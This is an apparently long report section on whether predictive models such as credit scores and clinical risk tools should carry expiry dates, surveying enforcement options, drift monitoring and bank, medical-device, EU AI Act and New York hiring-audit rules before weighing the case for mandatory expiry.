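An expiry date is easiest to enforce when the vendor keeps the model on its own computers. Customers send their cases through an application programming interface (API) and receive only the predictions, so the vendor can stop returning predictions once the date passes. Microsoft's speech service works this way.

A vendor that gives customers the model itself can put an end date in the licence. The copy still works after that date, so the vendor has to rely on audits and the threat of legal action. These may be enough to deter a bank or hospital with a reputation to protect, but they're unlikely to stop an anonymous user who has downloaded the model from the internet.

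Building an expiry date into the software doesn't reliably stop people from using a model after that date. Fu pointed out that a model is "effectively just zeros and ones" when someone loads it. The weights are a list of numbers, and the instruction to check the date is usually in separate code, so anyone with a copy of the weights can load them without running that code. For a simple clinical score, a doctor could even type the weights into a spreadsheet.

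Fu suggested giving each model a unique token on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and providing access to the model through an API. He acknowledged that the necessary tools didn't exist yet. Enforcement would depend mostly on the API, because a ledger can record who may use a model but can't stop anyone from running a leaked copy.

Kumar suggested training a model to give specific outputs after a certain number of uses. But fixed weights don't record uses, so other software would have to supply the count as an input. It would also have to supply the current date for a model that expires on a set date, and a user with a copy of the model could falsify either input.

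A Princeton analysis cited by VentureBeat found that retractions and disclaimers did little to stop companies from using flawed datasets, and that modified versions helped people get around restrictions. Users could similarly avoid a model's expiry date by making small changes to the model or training a new one on its predictions.

Fu expected the extra cost and inconvenience to discourage adoption. He preferred that engineers put social pressure on peers who use stale models. That might work for published research models, but outsiders rarely know the age of the model used to reject their loan application.

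### What runs after a lapse

When a custom model in Microsoft's speech service expires, live requests fall back to the latest general model for the same language and region, while requests to transcribe a batch of recordings fail with an error. The fallback keeps the service running, but Microsoft warns that it may not transcribe a customer's specialist vocabulary accurately. An error is more disruptive but hard to miss, whereas a hospital relying on the fallback might notice the change only when the names of drugs start to come out wrong.

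Whether to stop an expired model depends on what would replace it. Say the firm with the 6.3-month lifetime could have staff make the predictions by hand, which would cost £10,000 a month more than using a new model. At 6.3 months, the old model's excess losses are about £6,300 a month, so switching to manual predictions while waiting for a new model would cost the firm more until the old model's tenth month. A sensible rule would therefore set one date for starting the renewal and a later one for stopping the old model.

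The fallback needs testing too. When a model has been in use for years, the staff who used to do the work may have left or be out of practice.

### Calibration as a signal

Dhingra told VentureBeat that current models have no notion of time, so the API will probably have to enforce expiry. He was more interested in the idea that a model's confidence in its own predictions could indicate when it was due to expire. A well-designed model would become less confident as new cases grew less like the training data, and its owner could withdraw it when its average confidence fell below a limit.

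This would work for some covariate shifts, but not for concept drift that leaves the features unchanged, such as the doubling of the lender's defaults. Calibration measured against actual outcomes is a better signal. If surgeons had agreed to withdraw EuroSCORE once it predicted 1.5 deaths for every actual one, they would have withdrawn it before 2011. Kumar proposed a similar rule for fairness, in which the owner decides beforehand how a model's harms and benefits may be distributed across groups and treats the model as expired if the actual distribution departs from what was allowed.

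Rules like these combine monitoring with a mandatory stop. They adapt to how fast the model actually ages, but they need recent outcomes and someone to check them. A hospital could still set a date for a full revalidation, in case nobody has looked at the figures.

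## What laws and supervisors require after deployment

Many laws and supervisors call for monitoring a model after deployment, but few limit how long it may stay in use, so owners who set an expiry date usually do so by choice. When a law does set a date, that date usually applies to a certificate or an audit, and people can often keep using the model afterward.

### The yearly review at American banks

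Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). For 15 years, their main advice on models was the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve wrote it with the OCC, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017.

Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted". The reviewers had to decide whether the model was working as intended and whether the bank was testing it enough. This review could be much less work than a full validation, which involves examining the model's design, monitoring it in use and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

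The Federal Reserve recommended making that last comparison at intervals that match the model's forecast horizon. For a model that predicts defaults within a year, that means a yearly comparison, which could still miss a recent rise in defaults because of the label delay.

If a model's errors stayed outside limits that the bank had set in advance, the bank was supposed to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. But no model lapsed automatically, so a bank that missed a review could keep using its model, although its examiners might object. The Federal Reserve also stressed the value of validation in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic because recent data contains few losses.

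Models that determine how much capital a bank must hold were subject to stricter rules, such as the value-at-risk multiplier. The 2011 letter also mentions capital rules that explicitly require some banks to validate their models.

### Small banks and the annual validation

Many banks did more than SR 11-7 recommended. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for community banks, explains that the 2011 guidance called it good practice to validate every model fully "at some fixed interval". Some people took this to mean once a year, so even small banks with simple models carried out full annual validations, or set up modelling teams in case a supplier's model became unavailable.

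The confusion is understandable, because the guidance did recommend a yearly review, and a cautious bank would rather do extra work than argue with its examiner. But if a bank has 40 models and each validation takes three weeks, annual validation takes 120 weeks of work a year. Validating each model every three years would take an average of 40 weeks a year.

In a bulletin dated 6 October 2025, the OCC said that community banks (those with up to $30 billion in assets) don't have to validate their models every year. It also promised not to criticize a bank solely for how often it validates, if the bank has reasonable grounds for its choice. This partly restated earlier guidance, since the OCC (2011) had already allowed community banks with a few moderately complex models to do much less than large banks.

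### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The table compares the two.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Full validation | At some fixed interval | Timing depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes, and limits in the data |
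| Errors persistently outside the bank's limits | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |
| Reviewers | Generally staff with no role in building or using the model | Independence still matters, but rigour counts for more than the organization chart |
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |

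The new guidance still covers concept drift in substance. The Federal Reserve recommends checking whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. If it doesn't, the bank's own policy for deteriorating models determines the next step. A bank may only need to keep a model it considers immaterial on a list and watch for signs that it is becoming important. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, preferably with limits on its use or closer monitoring.

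The agencies also state that failing to follow SR 26-2 "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from managing models poorly. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" brings no criticism. So an examiner can't fault a bank just for going three years without validating a credit model, but could probably do so if the neglected model led the bank to take dangerous risks.

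Dropping the default of yearly review is a smaller legal change than it seems, because SR 11-7 never had the force of law, and in 2021 the agencies had already adopted rules saying that they don't enforce guidance as if it were law. In practice, though, the change could matter a lot. A bank that wants to leave a model unexamined for three years can choose that interval itself under SR 26-2, while under SR 11-7 it had to depart from the guidance.

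The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, also withdraws the OCC's handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. These documents and SR 11-7 are no longer in effect.

### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. The agencies considered these systems too new and fast-changing to include. They said they would soon publish a request for information on how banks manage models and use AI, including these systems.

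In mid-May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan, and it doesn't seem to have appeared by mid-November 2026. A different request from the FDIC, covered in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

The OCC has partly filled the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence and covers much more than hypothetical machines cleverer than people. In a footnote, the OCC explains that the April principles still apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so an ordinary credit or fraud model remains under SR 26-2.

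For the newer systems, a single validation may not be enough, because a supplier can change the model or a bank employee can change its instructions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists this among the framework's main points. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may base the frequency of their checks on how fast a system changes and how much harm it could do. They may monitor rare failures as well as average performance. These steps are optional, since the framework creates no new requirements and sets no date by which a system must be retested.

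### The Bank of England

British supervisors expect more. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles for managing model risk in May 2023. They took effect on 17 May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models.

These banks should sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, monitor their performance, and have independent staff revalidate them at regular intervals that depend on the tier. Each bank should also name a senior manager responsible for the whole system, and compare its practices with the principles at least once a year.

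*BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, a Risk.net article, reports that banks must rerun performance tests on models that recalibrate dynamically, and that experts expect much more intensive monitoring as a result. An expiry date could not replace these tests, because a model that keeps updating itself would always be too recent to expire.

The British principles are formally a statement of what the supervisor expects, although the article calls them a rule. SR 26-2 is also non-binding, and both let the frequency of validation vary by model. If a bank ignores the principles, British supervisors expect a plan to fix the shortcomings and have a named manager to ask about it, whereas the American agencies have said in advance that they won't object to non-compliance with SR 26-2 itself.

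### Changing a medical model with the FDA's permission

In the United States, most medical software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This authorization has no end date, so a model that the FDA cleared in 2020 can stay on sale indefinitely if the manufacturer doesn't change it.

A medical device manufacturer may need a new FDA authorization if it changes the device's model in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, so the rules used to make it easier to keep an outdated model than to update it. In December 2022, Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again.

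Guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the performance the new version must reach.
3. An assessment of the changes' benefits and risks.

For example, the makers of a chest-pain model like T-MACS could plan to recalibrate it every quarter on the latest patients. In the protocol, they might commit to releasing the new version only if it still detects at least 98% of heart attacks in a separate test set. As Rotalinti and colleagues note, a plan also covers how to reverse an update that makes the model worse.

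The plan lets a manufacturer update its model, but it doesn't generally set a deadline for retiring the old version. Rotalinti and colleagues write that such plans explicitly require manufacturers to anticipate and monitor changes, but the plans are optional, so this requirement can apply only to manufacturers that have chosen to have one.

Without a plan, the FDA depends largely on reports of harm. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning about them. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they recurred. This system is better suited to a device that breaks than to one that slowly becomes miscalibrated, because no single patient's record will show that a model's predicted risks are 30% too high.

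On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in actual use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The request imposed no new duties.

### The MHRA group's four questions about drift

The British regulator, the MHRA, has gone further in working out what to do once a model has drifted. Rotalinti and colleagues present the consensus of its working group, which included doctors, data scientists, regulators and people from industry. They suggest judging a case of drift by four things:

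- Its speed and direction. A sudden change leaves less time to respond, and even an unexpected improvement deserves a closer look.
- Its size. This could be a fall in AUROC, a rise in calibration error, or the number of patients who would now receive different treatment.
- Its cause, which clinical and technical experts should identify together.
- Its impact on patients, on legal duties, on fairness between groups and on the work of the hospital.

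A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic model might justify suspending the model at once, investigating the drift and telling the authorities. For a small, gradual drift in a screening model, closer monitoring and a planned recalibration may be enough. The manufacturer sets a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance. The group doesn't give numbers for either, because the tolerable error depends on what doctors use the model for.

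The scanner upgrade in Scotland would be an easy case because the change was sudden and large, and its cause was known. EuroSCORE is harder because it drifted so slowly that the problem seemed to need only routine maintenance until the errors had become large. A limit on calibration error would have caught the drift early, but a limit on AUROC might never have caught it.

Rotalinti and colleagues also suggest that thresholds may need updating as the consequences of drift become clearer. This makes sense when any visible harm appears some time after the drift. But a manufacturer could then raise a threshold that its model is about to reach, unless someone else has to approve the change.

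Another weakness of the group's diagram of the process is that it shows each intervention resetting the drift to zero. Updates can fail, so a model needs to be tested again after each one.

The manufacturer is mainly responsible for all this. Regulators usually use audits and required reports to check that the manufacturer is monitoring each model, rather than monitoring it themselves. The group's advice isn't binding, but manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter legal duties to monitor devices on the market since 16 June 2025. Data protection law can also apply. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office warned in March 2023 that drift can make the use of personal data unfair if nobody monitors the system and corrects it.

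### Five-year certificates for medical devices in the EU

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organization that governments authorize to assess products. Article 56 limits the certificate to five years. The notified body can extend it for up to five more years at a time, after a new assessment.

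This renewal is the closest any of these regimes comes to a revalidation. The manufacturer has to summarize what it has learned from monitoring the device since the last certificate, any changes to the device, and any relevant advances in medicine. For a model that predicts deaths from heart surgery, the summary should cover improvements in that surgery. However, the Regulation doesn't prescribe a particular test for models, so a manufacturer that has tracked only AUROC could submit a reassuring summary even though the model's predictions are poorly calibrated.

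During the five years, the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year. The manufacturer must also update its safety report every year for higher-risk devices and at least every two years for those in the next class down. Without these checks, five years would be a long time for a model that ages as fast as EuroSCORE.

An expired certificate stops the manufacturer from selling more copies of the device, but it generally doesn't stop a hospital from using the copy it already has. For the hospital, then, the expiry date is not what the previous section called a hard stop.

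The dates can also change. When the EU replaced its older device laws, there were too few notified bodies to reassess every device in time, so in March 2023 it extended many of the old certificates to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, if the manufacturer met certain conditions. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing the five-year maximum, so that certificates would normally have no end date. Notified bodies would instead review devices periodically, with the frequency depending on the risk.

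### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess whether a person is creditworthy, price a person's life insurance or screen job applicants. Models that detect financial fraud are exempt from the credit category, and a courier firm's model that predicts late parcels would normally not be high-risk.

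Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no schedule for these checks and no limit on how much accuracy a model may lose. Companies that use a system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it has become dangerous to people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

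Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate from a notified body expires after at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III, and after at most five years for AI in products such as toys and lifts that already have their own EU safety laws. The notified body can renew the certificate after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system no longer complies.

But most of the systems on the Annex III list never receive a certificate. For credit, insurance and hiring, providers assess their own systems, and only some biometric systems, such as those for recognizing faces, need a notified body. A lender's model therefore has no certificate to expire after four years. The provider must repeat its assessment after a substantial modification, but concept drift doesn't modify the model, so drift alone wouldn't require a new assessment.

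Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its expected lifetime and how often it needs maintenance. The provider chooses the lifetime, and the Act gives no method for calculating it, so it is in effect an advisory expiry date. But companies must follow the instructions, so a lender that used a model for years beyond its stated lifetime might be breaking the law. No court has tested this, because the duties don't apply yet.

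These EU requirements were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Exceptions include systems that public authorities use, which have a later deadline. This gives private lenders a reason to leave old models unchanged. If a lender deploys a credit model in 2027 and never changes it, the model could stay exempt for as long as it is in use, while a redesigned and more accurate replacement would have to comply.

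### New York City's one-year audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a legal expiry date for a predictive tool. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, and it covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

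The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit also doesn't test whether the people with the highest scores turn out to be good employees. Suppose concept drift has made a tool's scores no better than random numbers. The tool would select every group at about the same rate, so its ratios would be close to 1. It would do better in the audit than an accurate tool that selected one group slightly more often.

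Compliance seems to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the required publications from 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools. Employers also decide for themselves whether a tool plays a large enough part for the law to apply, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an audit has lapsed or was never required.

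### US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It applies mainly to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use and monitor them afterwards. They had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using systems that don't comply.

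*Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency checks its AI systems. The agency lists its systems each year, and a committee decides which are high-impact and checks whether they follow the required practices. The agency terminates non-compliant systems or takes them offline. Maslin, its chief AI officer, has the authority to order this and makes the final decision on waiver requests.

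The plan sets no limit on a model's error and no deadline for the agency to retest it. A system could be taken offline for missing paperwork, while a well-documented but inaccurate one stays in use until someone notices the errors.

### What expires under each regime

| Regime | What expires | After how long | What renews it | Are performance data required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, SR 11-7 (2011 to April 2026) | Nothing, but a review was due | 1 year | The bank's own review | Recommended |
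| US banks, SR 26-2 (since April 2026) | Nothing | No set period | Not applicable | Recommended, with no criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Bank of England principles | Nothing, but revalidation falls due | Depends on the model's tier | Independent revalidation | Expected by the supervisor |
| FDA authorization | Nothing | No end date | Not applicable | Reports of harm and certain malfunctions; more under some plans and orders |
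| MHRA group's advice | Nothing | When drift passes a threshold, the manufacturer acts | Not applicable | Yes, but the advice isn't binding |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | The manufacturer's certificate | At most 5 years | Reassessment by a notified body | Yes, from monitoring after sale |
| EU AI Act, systems with a certificate | The provider's certificate | At most 4 years (Annex III) or 5 years (regulated products) | Reassessment by a notified body | Yes, once the duties apply |
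| EU AI Act, credit, insurance and hiring | Nothing, but the instructions must state an expected lifetime | The provider decides | Not applicable | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| New York City hiring tools | The right to use the tool | 1 year after the last audit | A new bias audit | Selection rates by group, but not accuracy |
| US federal agencies, high-impact AI | Nothing | No set period | Not applicable | Yes, through continued monitoring |

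## The arguments for and against mandatory expiry

Most current rules leave it to owners to decide how often to retest a model. A mandatory expiry date would take that choice away, because using the model after the date would be illegal until its owner had revalidated or replaced it. People who want regular retesting rarely explain why it should be a legal deadline. The argument needs five premises:

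1. Conditions change enough to make models seriously worse.
2. Operators (the firms and hospitals that use the models) won't notice in time.
3. Retesting on a date set in advance finds failures that monitoring misses.
4. Losing a model for a while does less harm than continuing to use an outdated one.
5. A legal duty works better than leaving the date to the operator.

A law for all models needs all five premises to hold for most of them. If each premise were true of 80% of models, independently of the others, all five would be true of only about a third. The real share could be higher because the premises are linked. For example, an operator with no monitoring is slow to notice a failure and likely to benefit from an expiry date.

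### Do conditions change enough?

EuroSCORE eventually predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred, which shows how much a model in real use can deteriorate. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar problems in genetics. Scientists keep discovering new variants and doctors' guidelines change, so a model can become outdated even if its patient population stays much the same. The paper therefore recommends periodic revalidation.

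But many models hardly deteriorate. Before the pandemic, fewer than 5% of one-year-old models in the tests on American insurance claims had become noticeably worse at ranking patients. If a retest costs £5,000 and one model in 20 has failed, finding each failure costs £100,000. That may be worth paying for a model that guides heart surgery, but not for one that recommends films.

Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance which models will fail. A neural network can fail after a good first year while a simpler model trained on the same data stays accurate. This uncertainty justifies testing many models that turn out to be fine, but only if a failure would do serious harm. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025), a record of discussions at a 2024 symposium, notes that some models are more prone to distribution shift than others, so the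 right oversight depends on the model. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends oversight in proportion to risk.

### Will operators notice in time?

*A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 390 studies of clinical AI models published between March 2020 and December 2021. Only 9% mentioned any plan or method for updating the model. But 98% of the models were still research projects, and only eight were in use. Researchers who don't expect anyone to use their model have little reason to plan its maintenance. The review also excluded 80 studies of proprietary models whose developers hadn't disclosed their methods, so it provides little evidence about commercial products.

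Studies with an updating plan scored higher on a six-item quality checklist. However, having such a plan was one of the six items, so part of this relationship is automatic.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Users may still check a tool that has no such plan.

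Many American hospitals report that they monitor their predictive models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey from 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of them after introducing them, and 58% reported doing so for most or all. A further 18% answered "don't know", and about 3% reported no monitoring.

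These answers probably make regular monitoring look more common than it is. A hospital that had checked its models once, a month after installing them, could give the same answer as one that checks them every week. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and those with nothing to report may have been less likely to do so. But some of the "don't know" hospitals may have been monitoring their models, since the respondent was typically the chief information officer, and committees and department heads were more often responsible for evaluating models than IT staff were.

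Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 62% monitored most or all of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. There seems to be no comparable survey of lenders, retailers or courier firms. Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* reports that researchers think most predictive models are rarely re-evaluated, so a decline in performance may go unnoticed.

The model failures of 2020 are the best evidence against this premise, because operators noticed many of them quickly. But the pandemic was obvious, whereas EuroSCORE deteriorated over a decade without any single event to prompt a check. So the premise is most convincing for slow declines at hospitals and firms without regular checks.

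### Does a fixed date find what monitoring misses?

A monitor helps only if it is running, it measures the right thing and someone acts on its alarms. The scoping review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found that the most commonly reported measures were AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, and that researchers gave few reasons for choosing them. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed EuroSCORE's decline, which a compulsory retest that included calibration would have revealed.

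A monitor that included calibration would also have revealed it, probably sooner. A good monitor usually has all the data a retest would use. If outcomes arrive late, neither can detect a recent change.

An expiry date protects against failures of monitoring. Suppose that 80 out of 100 models have monitors that detect any serious failure within two months, and nobody monitors the other 20. With a yearly retest, a failed model among the 20 stays in use for six months on average instead of indefinitely. The retest adds very little for the other 80. Expiry dates therefore help mainly when models are unmonitored, unless the retest includes new evidence, such as expert diagnoses for a random sample of patients.

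Even expert diagnoses can be misleading when used to retest a model. Mashar, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, point out that radiologists who rely on an algorithm to find nodules may become less adept at finding them. If the same radiologists provide the correct answers for the retest, they may miss the nodules the algorithm misses, which would make it look better than it is. Mashar and colleagues suggest including outside doctors, although they may be less familiar with the hospital's equipment.

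### Does a lapse do less harm than continued use?

When a model lapses, its users have to rely on something else, such as staff judgement, an older model or a simple rule. Mashar and colleagues write that a hospital needs a sustainable substitute whenever it suspends an algorithm for retraining. They don't say what the substitute should be, and for some models there may not be a good one.

Suppose the date arrives and nobody has tested the model. F is the probability that it has become worse than its substitute. If it has, stopping it avoids a harm G. If it hasn't, stopping it causes a harm L. On average, stopping the model is better if

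F > L / (G + L)

For example, a sepsis alert saves four lives a year when it works, compared with staff working alone. When it has failed, it distracts the staff and causes one extra death a year. Then L is 4 and G is 1, so stopping an untested alert makes sense only if it is more than 80% likely to have failed. If only one alert in 20 has failed, G must be more than 19 times L for stopping untested alerts to make sense.

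Taken literally, the premise is false for most models. Supporters argue more convincingly that the threat of a lapse makes operators test their models in time. Suppose 100 hospitals use this alert, it has failed at 5% of them, and nobody would notice for another year without a deadline.

| | Few short lapses | Many long lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that test on time and repair any failure | 95 | 75 |
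| Hospitals that miss the deadline | 5 | 25 |
| Time without the alert after a missed deadline | 1 month | 6 months |
| Lives saved by repairs | 24 | 19 |
| Lives lost through lapses | 2 | 47 |

Whether the deadline saves lives therefore depends on how many hospitals miss it and for how long. Many hospitals could also lose an alert on the same day if a large supplier failed to renew it in time. Chang and colleagues report that 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some from their electronic health record supplier. A regulator could reduce the risk of simultaneous losses by staggering the dates or allowing a grace period.

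A deadline might also encourage hasty updates. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) write that stale clinical models need new training data but that updating them may introduce new risks. The law should therefore let an owner renew an old model that passes its test, rather than require the owner to replace it.

### Does a legal duty work better than the operator's choice?

A lender or hospital doesn't bear all the harm its model's errors cause, so it may choose a later expiry date than its customers or patients would want. The choice may also be hard. Regol and colleagues point out that owners usually have few examples to go on, don't know how large a shift will be and have to decide how serious a wrong prediction is. An expiry date set by law would relieve the owner of this decision, but lawmakers know even less about any particular model.

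The duty would be hardest on small operators. A £5,000 retest costs 10p per patient at a hospital that uses the model for 50,000 patients a year, and £5 per patient at one that uses it for 1,000. The small hospital also has less data for the test. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb that call for at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. A hospital that does 600 heart operations a year with 2.8% mortality has about 17 deaths a year, so it would need about six years to collect 100. If its model predicted 25 deaths in a year when 17 patients died, chance could still explain the difference, and the hospital might renew a model that overestimates risk by about half.

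Exempting small hospitals would leave out many of those that most need checks. University of Minnesota researchers studied 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023 and found that those with more money and technical expertise were more likely to have predictive models and to evaluate them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 61% of the hospitals with models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Mashar and colleagues warn that the extra work could discourage small hospitals, which may benefit most from such models, from using them at all.

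Hospitals could pool their results. Ten hospitals like the one above would together have 100 deaths in about seven months. Pooling would reveal a general decline in the model's performance, but could hide an error at one hospital, such as the effect of a new laboratory code.

Renewal could also become a formality. An owner who chooses the test, the data and the pass mark can usually find a combination that the model passes. New York's hiring audits have no pass mark. A law would have to specify at least which measures to report and what counts as failure, and the right limits differ between a sepsis alert and a credit score.

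Finally, an expiry date may lead people to trust a model too much before that date. A model that fails early in a one-year term remains officially valid for months. During that time, a manager might dismiss a doctor's complaint because the model passed its last test. A label could reduce this problem by giving the date of the last test instead of an expiry date, since the model's future accuracy can only be guessed.

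The case for a legal expiry requirement is strongest when people other than the operator bear most of the harm, the operator has enough outcome data to test the model meaningfully, and an outside party sets the passing standard. Few small hospitals meet all three conditions on their own.

### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. They object to the usual practice of testing a model on one or a few datasets from elsewhere and treating it as reliable everywhere, because many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about patients' bodies. They write that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and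 Mumbai, that would need explaining.

They propose the following steps:

1. Test the model on the hospital's past records, if it has suitable ones.
2. Run the model in "silent mode", which means recording its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compare them with what happens.
3. Adjust the model to the hospital using this data.
4. Start using it, and repeat the local tests over time.

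Local tests can also show whether the model is useful, which depends on what the staff do with its predictions. Two hospitals with equally accurate alerts can get different results if only one has enough nurses to respond.

There is good evidence that a model's accuracy depends on where it is used. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new group, the number of deaths could be anywhere from 23% to 189% of the number predicted. A single national expiry date would be the same for all of these places, even though the model could be badly wrong in some of them on its first day.

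A weakness of the proposal is that the model can't be tested fairly while doctors are using it, because treatment prompted by its warnings changes the outcomes. Switching back to silent mode, in which the predictions can't influence treatment, would solve this, but patients would go without the alert during the test.

Youssef and colleagues don't say how often hospitals should test their models or what should happen if a hospital skips a test. If the law set an interval and banned the use of untested models, their proposal would be a form of mandatory expiry, with a separate date for each hospital.

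### Re-examining models like doctors

Mashar and colleagues compare clinical models to doctors because both make or support medical decisions. They argue that the FDA's approach is closer to drug regulation and doesn't suit a tool that needs to adapt. A model trained in 2018 to recognize pneumonia, for example, can't distinguish it from COVID-19.

Mashar and colleagues propose that a new model first pass an examination and then work alongside doctors for a trial period, like a junior doctor under supervision. After that, each hospital would repeatedly test the model on cases it had assembled itself, and retrain the model if it did badly. A national panel would also test the model repeatedly, using a "golden test set" of cases chosen by the panel, to check that it still met a minimum standard. Mashar and colleagues prefer that an independent national body do this rather than the manufacturer.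 They don't propose a licence with an end date, but a regulator could add one by requiring a pass every few years, much as British doctors normally have to revalidate every five years.

A national test would make it harder for an owner to choose an easy one, but the comparison with doctors fails if the test is repeated unchanged. It makes sense to ask a doctor the same questions again because a doctor's knowledge can fade. A fixed model gives the same answers to the same cases every time, so it would always pass a test set it had passed before. The test can detect drift only if the panel changes the cases.

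Mashar and colleagues want the panel to update the cases after large changes in practice, such as a new treatment for stroke, but a slow decline in mortality like the one that undermined EuroSCORE might not prompt an update. Cases that experts select as typical usually won't have the same mix as real patients, so checking whether a predicted risk of 10% is right would still require the hospital's own data.

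### Compulsory monitoring without a date

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring should be standard for clinical AI. They describe current practice as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive". They say monitoring should use valid statistical tests that need few known outcomes, and should check separately for changes in the data and declines in performance. Operators could then respond when there is evidence of harm, instead of waiting for an expiry date or replacing a model that still works.

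*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a working system of this kind that hospitals can use to run AI on medical images. No model can appear on doctors' screens without a label that gives its intended use, calibration, performance in different groups and the date of its last revalidation. Doctors can rate each output, and a negative rating opens a questionnaire about the reason. If a model breaches its limits, the hospital revalidates it in silent mode and returns to an earlier version if this doesn't resolve the problem. Although the label includes a revalidation date, the model doesn't expire automatically.

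A monitoring duty would be new to some industries. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2025) covers factory AI that inspects medical devices for defects. Manufacturers currently don't generally have to revalidate such inspections unless they discover a problem. Under the AI Act, they would need regular performance reviews and a way to detect drift, even for a model they never retrain.

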